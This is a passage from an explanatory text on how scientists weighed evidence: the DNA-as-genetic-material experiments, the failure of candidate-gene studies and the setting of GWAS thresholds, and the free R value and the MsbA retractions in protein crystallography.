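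Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase, working at Cold Spring Harbor, studied the question using phages, viruses that infect bacteria. Their phage, T2, consists almost entirely of DNA and a protein coat around it. It attaches to a bacterium, and within about half an hour the cell bursts and releases many new phages. Whatever passes from the phage into the cell must therefore include the instructions for making more.

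Hershey and Chase (1952), in *Independent Functions of Viral Protein and Nucleic Acid in Growth of Bacteriophage*, used radioactive labels to track the phage's protein and DNA. Phage protein contains sulfur and DNA does not, while nearly all the phosphorus in a phage is in its DNA, so they labelled the protein with radioactive sulfur and the DNA with radioactive phosphorus. They let the phages attach to bacteria, then ran the mixture in a kitchen blender, which tore the empty phage coats off the cells.

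The blender removed 75% of the sulfur but only 15% of the phosphorus, and the bacteria could still produce new phages. Those new phages contained less than 1% of the parents' sulfur and at least 30% of their phosphorus.

Hershey and Chase's experiment separated protein from DNA much less cleanly than Avery's had. A quarter of the sulfur stayed with the bacteria. They concluded that the protein probably had no function in the growth of the phage inside the cell and that the DNA had "some function". They added that "further chemical inferences should not be drawn". *The Transformation Experiment of Frederick Griffith I*, a 2025 history, notes that some phage proteins do enter the cell with the DNA and that Hershey knew of proteins inside the coat.

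### Why the cruder experiment persuaded more people

Biologists nevertheless accepted Hershey and Chase's result quickly, and Hershey shared a Nobel Prize in 1969. Avery, who died in 1955, never received one. The Nobel Foundation's history says the committee had thought it best to wait, and some scientists did not accept his finding until Hershey and Chase published theirs.

Timing explains much of the difference. In 1944 many geneticists doubted that bacteria had genes, so a change in a bacterium's capsule might have had nothing to do with heredity in other organisms. Two years later Joshua Lederberg and Edward Tatum showed that bacteria can exchange and recombine genes.

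Erwin Chargaff, a biochemist at Columbia University, had also disproved the idea that DNA was a monotonous molecule. He had turned his laboratory almost entirely to DNA because of Avery's paper. If Levene's pattern were right, each base would make up a quarter of the DNA in every species. Chargaff found that the proportions vary between species. In human DNA, adenine and thymine each make up about 30% of the bases, and guanine and cytosine about 20% each. In the tuberculosis bacterium, the figures are closer to 15% and 35%. By 1951, these differences had shown that DNA was varied enough to carry information.

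The phage experiment also covered more inherited traits. Avery had transferred only one, while a phage's DNA seemed to direct the making of an entire virus, including its coat. Hershey was also addressing colleagues who knew his methods well. The biologist René Dubos, who had worked in Avery's laboratory, thought some of the phage researchers found Avery's chemical approach slow and pedestrian.

Hershey and Chase also benefited from coming second. Their data alone would have been weak support for a theory of the gene, but by then Avery's team had spent years ruling out contamination in a different system. Stegenga gives most weight to these changes in the surrounding evidence, an explanation that fits the dates better than any difference in quality between the two experiments.

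### The double helix

In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick, in Cambridge, proposed that DNA consists of two chains wound around each other. They relied on scale models and on X-ray photographs taken in London by Rosalind Franklin, Raymond Gosling and Maurice Wilkins. Watson recalled shifting cardboard cut-outs of the bases around until he saw that adenine joined to thymine has the same shape as guanine joined to cytosine (quoted in Rockefeller University, 1994). Pairs of equal size could form the steps of a regular spiral staircase.

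The pairing explained another of Chargaff's findings, that in every species the amount of adenine equals that of thymine and the amount of guanine equals that of cytosine. The pairing also suggested how a gene could be copied, because the sequence of one chain determines the sequence of the other. If the chains separate, each can serve as the template for a new partner.

The match with Chargaff's ratios was weaker evidence than it may seem, because Watson and Crick knew the ratios when they built the model. Such models could also be badly wrong. A few weeks earlier, the chemist Linus Pauling had published an incorrect structure for DNA with three chains. The copying scheme offered a better test, because Watson and Crick published it before anyone could check it.

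### Meselson and Stahl's three generations

Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl carried out that test at the California Institute of Technology. They grew the gut bacterium *E. coli* for 14 generations with a heavy form of nitrogen, until nearly all the nitrogen in its DNA was heavy (Meselson and Stahl, 1958, *The Replication of DNA in Escherichia coli*). They then added a large excess of ordinary, lighter nitrogen to the culture and took samples as the bacteria multiplied.

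Three ideas about how DNA is copied predicted different results. In Watson and Crick's scheme, the two chains of each molecule separate and each gains a new partner. In the second, the old molecule stays whole and the cell makes an entirely new one beside it. In the third, the cell breaks up the old chains and scatters the pieces among all the copies.

| Generations in light nitrogen | Chains separate | Old molecule stays whole | Pieces scatter |
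|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all heavy | all heavy | all heavy |
| 1 | all half-heavy | 1/2 heavy, 1/2 light | all half-heavy |
| 2 | 1/2 half-heavy, 1/2 light | 1/4 heavy, 3/4 light | all one-quarter heavy |
| 3 | 1/4 half-heavy, 3/4 light | 1/8 heavy, 7/8 light | all one-eighth heavy |

The first column of predictions can be derived by counting heavy chains. One heavy molecule has two heavy chains. After one generation there are two molecules, each with one old heavy chain and one new light one. After two generations there are four molecules but still only two heavy chains, so two molecules are half-heavy and two are light. After *n* generations, two out of every 2ⁿ molecules are half-heavy.

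Heavy and light DNA differ in density by less than 1%. To tell them apart, Meselson and Stahl spun the DNA in a caesium chloride solution for 20 hours at 44,770 revolutions per minute. The spinning made the solution denser towards the outside, and each kind of DNA collected in a band where the solution matched its density.

After one generation they saw a single band at 50% of the distance between light and heavy DNA, with an uncertainty of 2 percentage points. This ruled out the idea that the old molecule stays whole. After two generations they saw two equal bands, one half-heavy and one light. If the old DNA had been scattered through the new molecules, there would have been a single band one-quarter of the way from light to heavy. In later samples the light band grew and the half-heavy band faded but stayed in the same position.

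When they also heated the half-heavy DNA, it separated into a heavy portion and a light one, each with about half the original molecular weight. This ruled out a scheme in which the chains break and rejoin during copying. Delbrück, who had proposed that scheme, submitted the paper to the journal.

Meselson and Stahl wrote that their results were in "exact accord" with Watson and Crick's model, but they did not claim to have proved it. They had shown that DNA divides into two halves that survive copying, but not that each half is a single chain. Salmon DNA puzzled them because it kept its full molecular weight when they heated it.

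### Agreement between methods with different errors

These results bear on several questions. Avery and Hershey each tested whether DNA carries heredity. Chargaff showed that DNA varies enough to do so, Watson and Crick proposed how it could be copied, and Meselson and Stahl tested the copying. Stegenga calls their convergence "robustness", a term common among philosophers.

As with Goldman's agreeing experts, the value of the second result depends on whether both experiments could have gone wrong in the same way. Avery's most likely error was a contaminant that survived purification. Hershey and Chase did not purify anything, so a protein that happened to resist chloroform could not have misled them. Their weak point was the material that the blender failed to remove, which could not have affected Avery's experiment. It would have taken a considerable coincidence for both experiments to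 be wrong in unrelated ways.

However, the same error could have affected both experiments. A genetic protein bound tightly to DNA might have stayed with it through Avery's purification and followed it into Hershey's bacteria. Repeating either experiment would not have ruled this out. The double helix made it much less plausible, because DNA alone now had a structure that could store and copy a sequence. X-ray photographs, chemists' measurements of the bases, and the density of DNA labelled with heavy nitrogen all fitted that structure, and protein contamination would not easily explain why.

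Mirsky changed his mind. In 1956 he cited Avery's work as evidence that DNA has a specific role in heredity, and in 1968 he wrote that DNA had been "conclusively shown" to be the genetic material 25 years earlier.

Convergence is a looser standard than a significance threshold. Nobody specified how many methods had to agree or how different they had to be, so biologists made up their minds at different times. In the early 1960s, some leading genetics textbooks still described genes as proteins, or as compounds of protein and nucleic acid.

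### A shared virus and a summer course

Other laboratories could add to the evidence from transformation only if they could make the method work, and it was difficult. Avery and colleagues reported that batches of broth varied unpredictably and that they could find a suitable serum only by trying it. Of four variants that arose from their harmless strain, only one could be transformed. A laboratory that failed to repeat the result might have had the wrong serum, so its failure was weak evidence against DNA as the genetic material.

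Phage researchers dealt with this problem by agreeing to use the same viruses and bacteria. Delbrück and Salvador Luria had started an informal group in 1941. Laboratories were using different phages on different bacteria, so nobody could tell whether conflicting results came from a mistake or a different virus. In 1944 Delbrück persuaded the group to concentrate on seven phages, named T1 to T7, and to grow them on one strain of *E. coli*, strain B, under standard conditions. Hershey and Chase later used T2, one of the seven, and Meselson and Stahl grew strain B.

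Delbrück also taught newcomers the technique. In 1945 he organised the first of 26 yearly phage courses at Cold Spring Harbor, according to National Academies Press' *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*, and he was the main instructor for the first three. The course was open to biochemists and physicists as well as biologists. Maloy's *Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Courses in Phage and Bacterial Genetics* credits the course and its successors with giving generations of scientists hands-on experience of new methods. People who had done such experiments could judge Hershey's paper from experience. They also met at the laboratory's meetings. Cobb (2013) describes 272 scientists crowding into the laboratory's new lecture hall in June 1953 for a symposium on viruses, where Watson presented the double helix.

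Standardising had a drawback. All seven T phages kill the bacteria they infect, and Delbrück long doubted reports that some phages can lie dormant inside their hosts for generations. André Lwoff, working in Paris with a different bacterium, showed in 1950 that they can. Sharing a strain makes it easier for researchers to check a colleague's work for mistakes, but they cannot tell from that strain alone which results are peculiar to it.

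### Was Avery ignored?

A popular version of this history holds that Avery found the answer in 1944 and that biologists overlooked it for eight years. In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972), Gunther Stent, a molecular biologist who had belonged to Delbrück's group, argued that Avery's discovery was premature. He used the term for any discovery whose implications cannot be connected to generally accepted knowledge by a series of simple logical steps. In his account, geneticists knew of Avery's result and did not distrust it, but they could not connect it to anything else they knew.

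There is good evidence that they knew of it. Stegenga counts more than 300 citations of the work between 1945 and 1954. Luria and the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky both visited Avery in the 1940s, and transformation was a prominent subject at the 1946 Cold Spring Harbor symposium. Lederberg wrote a reply to Stent that *Scientific American* did not publish, and recalled elsewhere that he had used the 1944 paper throughout his genetics teaching.

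But many who cited Avery avoided saying what he had found. One speaker at the 1946 symposium described the transforming substance as a nucleoprotein, a compound of nucleic acid and protein. When the Royal Society gave Avery its Copley Medal in 1945, it cited his work on immunity and did not mention DNA. The New York Academy of Medicine did name the discovery when it awarded him its gold medal for 1944.

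The citations disprove the popular story that Avery's paper was neglected. They are weaker evidence against Stent's thesis, which never depended on geneticists being unaware of the paper. Mirsky and Chargaff are stronger evidence against it. Mirsky distrusted the result for a sound chemical reason. Chargaff saw at once that DNA must vary between species if Avery was right, and set out to measure it, so the logical steps were available to a chemist who took the result seriously. Wyatt (1975), in *Knowledge and Prematurity*, argued that technical factors had also mattered, which is plausible given the trouble with the serum.

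Later recollections are unreliable evidence of what people thought at the time. In 1956 Lederberg wrote only that the transforming material was "intimately connected with the stuff of heredity", and warned readers to note the criticisms made by Mirsky and others. Two years later, in his Nobel lecture, he said that the transfer of other traits by the same mechanism could "only mean" that genes are made of DNA.

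## Genetic associations: a field with more claims than it could check

Once biologists knew that genes are made of DNA, they could look for differences in DNA that make some people more likely to fall ill. They succeeded with diseases such as cystic fibrosis and Huntington's, where a fault in one gene has such a large effect that it is easy to trace through families. Depression, diabetes and heart disease also run in families, but no single fault accounts for them. In the 1990s, testing a person's DNA at a chosen spot became cheap, and researchers were soon publishing far more claims about common diseases than anyone had properly checked.

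### A plausible story for every gene

A typical study began with a "candidate gene", one that biologists had some reason to suspect of playing a role in a disease. People's copies of a gene differ at certain places, and geneticists call these differences variants. Researchers compared how often a variant occurred in patients and in healthy people. If the difference was statistically significant, they reported an association between the gene and the disease.

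The most popular candidate for depression was *SLC6A4*, a gene involved in transporting serotonin, the brain chemical that many antidepressants act on. It comes in a short and a long version, which early laboratory methods could easily tell apart. *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* (Border and colleagues, 2019) describes how researchers proposed other hypotheses when the first promising results did not hold up consistently. In 2003 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported that the short version mattered in combination with stressful life events, and by mid-2018 other papers had cited theirs more than 8,000 times. Other researchers suggested that a different variant in the same gene was responsible, or that the effect was limited to certain kinds of depression.

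Each of these ideas was reasonable, but each gave researchers more tests to run and more chances to find a link by luck. Biologists could give equally plausible explanations involving genes for dopamine, nerve growth or the body clock. By 2013, according to *The Genetics of Major Depression*, researchers had tested almost 200 genes for a link with depression, and few groups agreed.

### Six associations out of 166

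*A comprehensive review of genetic association studies* (Hirschhorn and colleagues, 2002) counted more than 600 reported associations between common variants and diseases. Researchers had studied 166 of them at least three times, and only six of those had replicated consistently. According to *Genetics in psychiatry*, this meant a positive result in at least 75% of the follow-up studies. One of the six was the link between the gene *APOE* and Alzheimer's disease.

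Well over half of the other 160 had been found again at least once, but this is weak evidence that they were real. If ten groups look for an effect that does not exist, there is a 40% chance that at least one will get a p-value below 0.05. A later analysis pooled the follow-up studies for 25 associations and found support for eight, mostly with small effects. The literature therefore contained some real discoveries, but a reader could not tell from a single paper whether its finding was one of them.

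Pooling published studies is also unreliable if researchers publish mainly their successes. Border and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies from 2000 to 2009 that looked for genes whose effect depends on a person's surroundings. In the review, 96% of the new findings were significant, compared with 27% of replication attempts. The failed replications had larger samples than the successful ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the effects were real.

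Border and colleagues retested the depression genes using data on about 620,000 people, much of it from UK Biobank, a research database of British volunteers. They chose the 18 most studied genes and preregistered their analysis. For 16 of these genes, they could also test the variant that most earlier studies had used. They tested these variants against eight measures of depression, for up to 128 tests, with a significance threshold of 0.05/16, or about 0.003. Chance alone would produce 0.4 positive results on average, and they found one, in which the variant changed a score for current symptoms by less than 2%. The short version of *SLC6A4* had no clear effect, with or without childhood trauma, and the 18 genes as a group were no more closely related to depression than other genes.

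Defenders of candidate genes had argued that large databases measure depression too crudely, often by questionnaire. The objection is serious because bad measurements can hide a real effect. Border and colleagues answered it by simulating data in which coin tosses decided half of the diagnoses and half of the trauma records. A sample as large as theirs would still almost certainly have detected the effects claimed by small studies. Their data also passed a positive control, which checks whether a method can detect an effect already known to be real. Childhood abuse, an established risk factor, raised the odds of depression by about 66%.

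In CU Boulder's *Do 'depression genes' exist?* (2019), the study's senior author, Matthew Keller, stressed that depression is still heritable, but through a very large number of variants with tiny effects.

### What share of positive results are true?

The earlier calculation about 1,000 ideas, one in ten of them true, works for any field. Suppose researchers test N hypotheses, of which a share π are true. Power is the chance of detecting a true one, and α is the significance threshold. On average they will get

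true positives = N × π × power

false positives = N × (1 − π) × α.

Dividing the true positives by the total makes N cancel out:

share of positive results that are true = (π × power) / (π × power + (1 − π) × α).

Now suppose that geneticists test a million variants, of which 100 really affect a disease, with a power of 80%.

| Threshold | True positives | False positives | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
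| 0.05 | 80 | about 50,000 | 0.16% |
| 0.001 | 80 | about 1,000 | 7.4% |
| 5 in 10 million | 80 | 0.5 | 99.4% |
| 5 in 100 million | 80 | 0.05 | 99.9% |

With the usual threshold of 0.05, the 80 real discoveries are lost among 50,000 false ones. With a threshold of 5 in 100 million, geneticists could run 20 such searches and expect one false positive in total.

A researcher cannot safely use a threshold of 0.05 even when testing one variant instead of a million. Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008), in *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans*, consider someone who picks one variant at random and gets a p-value of 0.05. This person has done only one test, so there is nothing to correct for, but it would still be absurd to believe the result because hardly any variants affect the disease.

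This is easier to see if we write the formula in terms of odds:

odds after a positive result = odds before × power / α.

With a power of 80% and a threshold of 0.05, a positive result multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by 16. A hypothesis that starts at 2 to 1 against ends at 8 to 1 in favour. A random variant in the example above starts at about 10,000 to 1 against, so a positive result still leaves the odds at about 625 to 1 against. A candidate gene's biological story was supposed to improve the starting odds, but reaching 2 to 1 against would have required an improvement of about 5,000-fold.

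Samples were also often too small to detect realistic effects. The strongest signal in a large 2018 study of depression was a variant that changes the odds of the illness by 4.4%. Detecting it with 80% power takes about 34,100 people, even at a significance threshold of 0.05. The median sample in the review of 103 studies was 345 people, about a hundredth as many, which makes the random error ten times as large. A study of that size would detect the variant about 6% of the time, and would get a false positive 5% of the time if the variant had no effect. A positive result would therefore multiply the odds that the association is real by only 1.2.

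To reach significance, such a study would also have to greatly overestimate the effect. For a similarly common variant, the estimated change in the odds would have to be about 35%. This helps explain why small studies so often reported large effects.

### Where 5 in 100 million comes from

By the late 2000s geneticists had moved to genome-wide association studies, which test hundreds of thousands of variants across all the chromosomes without choosing candidates first. The standard p-value threshold for these studies is 5 in 100 million, or 5 × 10⁻⁸. The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of even one false positive at about 5% by dividing 0.05 by the number of independent tests. For a million tests, this gives 0.05/1,000,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁸.

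People have many more than a million variants, but we inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together, so testing two neighbouring variants is often close to testing the same one twice. The number of independent tests was therefore hard to work out.

Neil Risch and Kathleen Merikangas proposed the figure in 1996, before such studies were possible. They assumed 100,000 genes, five variants per gene and two tests per variant, one for each of its forms, for a total of a million tests. Humans turned out to have far fewer genes, but better methods gave similar answers. The HapMap project, which catalogued human genetic variation, studied ten regions in detail and estimated 150 independent tests for every 500,000 letters of DNA, or about 900,000 for the whole genome of about 3 billion letters.

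Dudbridge and Gusnanto used a method like Fisher's shuffled cups of tea. They took DNA data from about 3,000 British people who had served as healthy controls and randomly divided them into pretend patients and pretend controls. Any association between a variant and the pretend disease had to be due to chance. They repeated this 10,000 times and recorded the smallest p-value each time. After allowing for variants that the data did not cover, they estimated that a threshold of 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ would produce a false positive in only 5% of rounds. The three estimates rest on quite different assumptions, so their agreement is reassuring, but Dudbridge and Gusnanto advised treating such thresholds as informal guidelines.

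A stricter threshold also makes real effects harder to detect. In the table above, power stays at 80% only because the example assumes that the samples grow as the threshold falls. With 34,100 people, the power to detect the depression variant would drop from 80% at a threshold of 0.05 to about 0.4% at 5 × 10⁻⁸. To reach the threshold of 0.05, a result must lie 1.96 standard errors from zero, and for 5 × 10⁻⁸ it must lie 5.45 away. A power of 80% requires a further 0.84 in each case, and the necessary sample grows with the square of the total:

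(5.45 + 0.84)² / (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 5.

Geneticists would therefore need about 170,000 people, only five times as many as they would need with a threshold a million times looser. Most of the difficulty came from how small the effects were, because halving an effect quadruples the necessary sample.

### The Wellcome Trust consortium

Few groups could recruit that many patients alone, so researchers formed consortia. One of the first large ones was the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium, which published its main results in 2007. It cost £9 million and brought together 50 research groups and 200 scientists, according to the Sanger Institute's *Largest ever study of genetics of common diseases* (2007). The consortium tested about 500,000 variants in 2,000 patients for each of seven diseases and compared each group of patients with the same 3,000 controls.

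The study used a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁷, ten times looser than the later standard, and justified it with the odds formula. If the genome has a million independent regions and about ten of them contain a detectable gene for a disease, the starting odds are 100,000 to 1 against any given region containing one. With a power of 50%, a positive result multiplies the odds by 0.5/(5 × 10⁻⁷), or a million, so the final odds are 10 to 1 in favour.

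The consortium also checked for differences between patients and controls that had nothing to do with disease, the most important of which was ancestry. A variant near the gene for digesting milk, for example, is more common in some parts of Britain than in others. If most of the patients came from one region and most of the controls from another, the variant would appear to be associated with the disease. The consortium excluded 153 people whose DNA indicated ancestry from outside Europe, then compared the rest across 12 regions of Britain. Thirteen stretches of DNA varied strongly by region, and none was among the disease results.

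The consortium drew its controls from two sources, blood donors and a group of people born in 1958, and compared the two groups with each other. Neither group had been chosen for having a disease, so large differences between them would have pointed to faulty sampling or laboratory work, but the consortium found few. As a positive control, it checked whether its main analysis detected 15 associations that earlier studies had firmly established. The analysis detected 13, and both misses had technical explanations.

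The study found 24 strong associations, including nine for Crohn's disease and seven for type 1 diabetes, but none for high blood pressure. About half of the 24 were already known. Follow-up studies soon confirmed all but one of the new associations they tested, and the result for that one was unclear. *Optimizing the Power of Genome-Wide Association Studies* points out that the study was designed to detect variants that raise the odds of a disease by 50% to 70%, so it missed many variants with weaker effects.

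### How the standard spread

In June 2007, a working group from two US research institutes published guidance in *Nature* on what counts as replicating a genetic association. *Is Replication the Gold Standard for Validating Genome-Wide Association Findings?* reports that journal reviewers commonly asked for evidence from a second sample. *How to Interpret a Genome-wide Association Study* (Pearson and Manolio, 2008) reported nearly 100 regions of DNA with replicated associations to as many as 40 common diseases.

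*Is Replication the Gold Standard* also warned that many results would be hard to replicate even with well-designed studies. That is true when effects are small, but researchers can calculate how many failures to expect. Border and colleagues took the 16 strongest associations from one large depression study and looked for them in UK Biobank. Given the low power, they expected between two and seven to reach their threshold, and three did. Someone who treated each failure to replicate as a refutation would have rejected 13 associations, many of them probably real.

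Another test is whether a result holds up in larger samples, where a real association should become more significant and a chance one should fade. *How genome-wide association studies (GWAS) made traditional candidate gene studies obsolete* (Duncan, Ostacher and Ballon, 2019) traces the strongest common association with schizophrenia through three studies. Its p-value was just under 5 × 10⁻⁸ with about 7,000 people in 2009, about 2 × 10⁻¹² with 52,000 in 2011, and below 10⁻³⁰ with 150,000 in 2014. Candidate-gene results, by contrast, became less clear as more studies appeared.

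Sharing data made these comparisons possible. Many groups publish summary data, which give the estimated effect and p-value for every variant without revealing any individual's DNA. Other researchers can then see the results that missed the threshold too, so it is much harder to report only the successes.

The largest studies now include millions of people. *Trans-ancestry genome-wide study of depression identifies 697 associations* (2025) combined data on 688,808 people with depression and 4.4 million controls from 29 countries. Dolan (2026) reports in *Common genetic variants matter more in Alzheimer's than scientists thought* that an Alzheimer's study published in 2026 included 2.8 million people and found 127 associated regions, 48 of them new.

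Samples this large usually involve cruder measurements. Clinical interviews contributed only 4% of the statistical weight in the depression study, which otherwise relied on health records, questionnaires and people's own reports of a diagnosis. The Alzheimer's study counted some adults as partial cases because a parent had dementia. The depression researchers checked whether the cruder measurements mattered by comparing results across the different ways of identifying patients, and found a clear disagreement in only one of 570 regions.

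The 2025 study also gave one of the old candidates new support. Its strongest result for any single gene was for *DRD2*, a dopamine receptor gene. *DRD2* was one of Border and colleagues' 18 candidates and had already shown a signal in one of their two datasets. But 1,568 of the 18,737 genes in the new analysis were significant, so 18 genes chosen at random would typically include one or two of them. The *DRD2* result therefore does little to vindicate the way researchers had chosen candidates.

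### What an association leaves open

A reliable association does not explain how a disease develops. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so the one a study detects may only be a marker for another that has the effect. Duncan and colleagues note that only about 1% of the variants linked to schizophrenia lie in the parts of genes that code for proteins. Many of the others may influence how active a gene is, but it is often unclear which gene. The 2025 depression study tried to identify the genes by looking for effects on RNA and effects on protein levels. The first method pointed to 75 genes and the second to 10 proteins, with no overlap.

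Results also transfer poorly between populations. Researchers can add up a person's variants to get a score that predicts risk. In the depression study, such scores explained up to 5.8% of the variation in risk among people of European ancestry, but in the largest sample of people of African ancestry they had no detectable relationship with depression. One likely reason is that a marker occurs together with the variant it stands for more often in some populations than in others. The underlying causes may be more widely shared. *High Trans-ethnic Replicability of GWAS Results Implies Common Causal Variants* compared studies of 28 diseases and found that many associations held in both Europeans and East Asians.

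More varied samples would help separate these explanations, but they are still scarce. The 2026 Alzheimer's data were 91% European by statistical weight. Separate analyses found 114 regions in Europeans, three in people of African ancestry and two in East Asians. This gap probably reflects sample size more than biological differences.

Not every field has adopted the geneticists' standard. *Major Depressive Disorder* reports that an expert panel at the US National Institute of Mental Health recommended abandoning candidate-gene studies of behaviour and mental illness. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a 2026 review, still found studies claiming that a single variant changes how exercise affects depression. The review calls many of these claims biologically plausible but considers one common variant unlikely to have a large and repeatable effect of this kind.

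### The same arithmetic for any cheap hypothesis

The formula for the share of true results applies whenever a new method makes hypotheses easier to produce, whether the method is a DNA test or an AI system that proposes ideas. With 80% power, a laboratory that tested the 1,000 ideas in the earlier example would get 80 true positives and 45 false ones. Suppose a new tool then lets it test 100,000 ideas, of which 200 are true. The laboratory would get 160 true positives, twice as many as before, but also almost 5,000 false ones, and the share of positive results that are true would fall from 64% to 3%.

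A persuasive explanation for each hypothesis would help only if true hypotheses had better explanations than false ones. The depression genes show that explanations can convince experts and still be of little help.

Because the genome is finite, geneticists could estimate how many independent tests it allows and set a threshold accordingly. Other fields may lack this advantage, since the ideas that a person or program might propose have no such limit. Researchers can still estimate what share of a source's hypotheses are true by thoroughly testing a random sample, including any that look unpromising.

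## Protein structures: held-out data, open deposits and blind contests

A geneticist who tests a million variants has a million chances of a false positive, and biologists who work out the shapes of proteins run a similar risk even when they make only one claim. A model of one protein contains thousands of adjustable numbers, and a computer can tune them until even a wrong model agrees with the measurements. Biologists guarded against this by keeping some of the data out of the fitting, and later by holding contests in which no contestant could see the answers.

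### Fitting atoms to X-ray data

A protein is a chain of amino acids folded into a particular shape. To find the shape, crystallographers crystallize the protein and pass X-rays through the crystal. The crystal scatters the beam into thousands of spots, called reflections, and the brightness of each spot gives the amplitude, or strength, of the wave that made it. Crystallographers also need each wave's phase, which is where its crests fall relative to those of the other waves, but the detector doesn't record phases. They often estimate them by adding a few heavy atoms to the crystal and measuring how the reflections change.

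Crystallographers use the amplitudes and phases to calculate a map of where the electrons are, which looks like a cloudy tube wherever the chain runs. They fit a model of the chain into the tube, and a program then shifts the model's atoms to improve the match with the measured amplitudes. This step, called refinement, can hide mistakes. Crystallographers use the refined model to calculate better phases and draw a new map, so if the model is wrong, the new map will tend to resemble it anyway.

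The traditional measure of the match is the R-factor:

R = Σ |F_obs − F_calc| / Σ F_obs

Here F_obs is the measured amplitude of a reflection, F_calc is the amplitude calculated from the model, and Σ is the sum over all reflections. If three reflections have measured amplitudes of 100, 60 and 40 and calculated amplitudes of 90, 70 and 35, the absolute differences add up to 25 and the measured amplitudes to 200, so R is 12.5%. Atoms placed at random give an R of about 59%, and published protein structures average about 20%.

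A low R means little if the model has enough freedom. A model of a 2,000-atom protein needs about 8,000 numbers, three for each atom's position and one for how much it moves. Resolution is measured in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre, and neighbouring carbon atoms are about 1.5 Å apart. At a resolution of 2 Å, the protein's crystal might give 17,000 reflections, but at 4 Å it would give only about 2,000. Known bond lengths and angles restrict where the atoms can go, but at 4 Å they still leave enough freedom for a wrong model to fit the data.

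### Brünger's free R

In *Free R value* (1992), the crystallographer Axel Brünger noted that researchers had recently refined several incorrect models to fairly good R values. Brünger's remedy was to test models on held-out data, which are kept from whoever builds the model so that the test is fair. Before refinement, the crystallographer sets aside a random sample of the reflections, usually 5% to 10%, which the program never uses to adjust the atoms. Afterwards the crystallographer calculates the free R, which is the R value for these reflections alone.

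If a change to the model brings the atoms closer to their true positions, it should improve the match with both sets of reflections. A change that only fits noise will improve the ordinary R but leave the free R unchanged or make it worse. Some gap between the two values is normal, and the average free R in published structures is about 25%.

Gerard Kleywegt and Alwyn Jones, at Uppsala University, showed in 1995 how large the gap can get. They took a protein whose structure they knew and deliberately traced its chain backwards through the map, so that nearly every amino acid was in the wrong place. After refinement the model had an R of about 21%, which would have looked respectable in a journal. Its free R was about 62%, no better than the value for atoms placed at random.

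### A sign error and five retractions

Free R did not prevent the best-known failure in the field. Between 2001 and 2005, Geoffrey Chang's group at the Scripps Research Institute in California published five papers on the structures of MsbA and EmrE, two proteins that move substances across bacterial membranes. All five structures were wrong. *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA* (Jeffrey, 2009) reconstructs how this happened.

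Reflections come in pairs, and heavy atoms in the crystal make one member of each pair slightly brighter than the other. Crystallographers tell a structure from its mirror image by which one is brighter. A program written in the group's laboratory swapped the two, which reversed the sign of every difference, so the map came out as a mirror image.

Proteins contain many helices, which nearly always twist to the right. In a sharp map that had been reversed, a crystallographer would see them twisting to the left and know that something was wrong. Chang's first map had a resolution of 4.5 Å, at which a helix looks like a plain rod. The group built normal right-handed helices into the reversed map and then joined many of them in the wrong order.

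To test whether the standard statistics could have revealed the swap, Jeffrey reversed the sign in two sets of good data. In the sharper set, a common measure of phase quality was 73.5% for the correct data and 73.6% for the reversed data. In the second set, which had a resolution of 3.8 Å, the direction of the helices was still visible in the map, but it became very hard to see when Jeffrey redrew the map at 4.5 Å.

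The free R of the first MsbA model was 45%, at the top of the range for structures of similar resolution. The group attributed this to disorder in the crystal and fitted 16 slightly different copies of the model at once, which lowered the free R to 38%. Each extra copy gave the program more numbers to adjust. The held-out reflections were also less independent than they seemed. Each repeating unit of the crystal contained several nearly identical copies of the protein, so a held-out reflection could be closely related to one the program had used. In three of the five structures, the group had discarded the weakest reflections, which tends to lower both R values.

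Jeffrey compares four of the wrong models with the corrected ones:

| Structure | Wrong model: R | Wrong model: free R | Corrected model: R | Corrected model: free R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MsbA, *E. coli* | 27% | 38% | 28% | 31% |
| MsbA, *Salmonella* | 28% | 33% | 34% | 36% |
| EmrE with a bound molecule | 28% | 35% | 33% | 36% |
| EmrE alone | 32% | 35% | 34% | 36% |

In three of the four cases, the wrong model had a better free R than the corrected one, so a reader who relied on free R alone would have preferred it. The groups refined the wrong and corrected models differently, so the values are not strictly comparable. The gap between R and free R was a better guide because it was smaller for every corrected model. Jeffrey suspects that the group behind the wrong models cared more about getting free R into a publishable range than about checking carefully how the model fitted the map.

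The error came to light in September 2006, when Roger Dawson and Kaspar Locher, in Zurich, published the structure of Sav1866, a relative of MsbA from a different bacterium. Its helices were arranged quite differently, in a way that agreed with earlier chemical experiments and electron-microscope images of a related human protein. The resolution was 3.0 Å, and RCSB PDB's *Multidrug ABC transporter SAV1866* lists an R of 25.5% and a free R of 27.2%. Chang's group then traced the error to what Science's *A Scientist's Nightmare* (2006) called a "homemade data-analysis program". They retracted three papers in *Science*, and two more retractions followed in other journals. Locher told Gawrylewski, in *Retractions unsettle structural bio*, that the field might never have seen a retraction on this scale.

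Some biochemists already had results that contradicted Chang's structures. The biologist Gregory Petsko, quoted in *Sign Error => Five Papers Retracted* (2007), wrote that several of them could not publish, and that at least one had a grant application rejected because the data disagreed with the structure. Reviewers sided with the most detailed method when the methods disagreed, whereas biologists had judged DNA's role in heredity by whether different methods agreed.

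### What open deposits made possible

Crystallographers share their structures through the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven entries. Over the following decades, journals began to require authors to deposit each structure's atomic coordinates. In 2008, the archive began requiring the experimental data as well.

Coordinates let another researcher check whether a model is chemically plausible. With the measured reflections, the researcher can also recalculate R and free R, draw the map and look for places where the model doesn't fit it. Jeffrey complains that for some of the MsbA and EmrE structures, including corrected ones, the group deposited only one atom per amino acid, which made such checks much harder.

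Deposited data have also exposed probable fraud that readers could not have detected from the original paper alone. In 2007 Bert Janssen and colleagues examined the data behind another group's structure of C3b, an immune protein. Protein crystals are full of disordered water, which affects the reflections at the smallest scattering angles in a recognisable way, and these data showed no sign of it. The other group's university later concluded that someone had probably fabricated the structure, along with several others.

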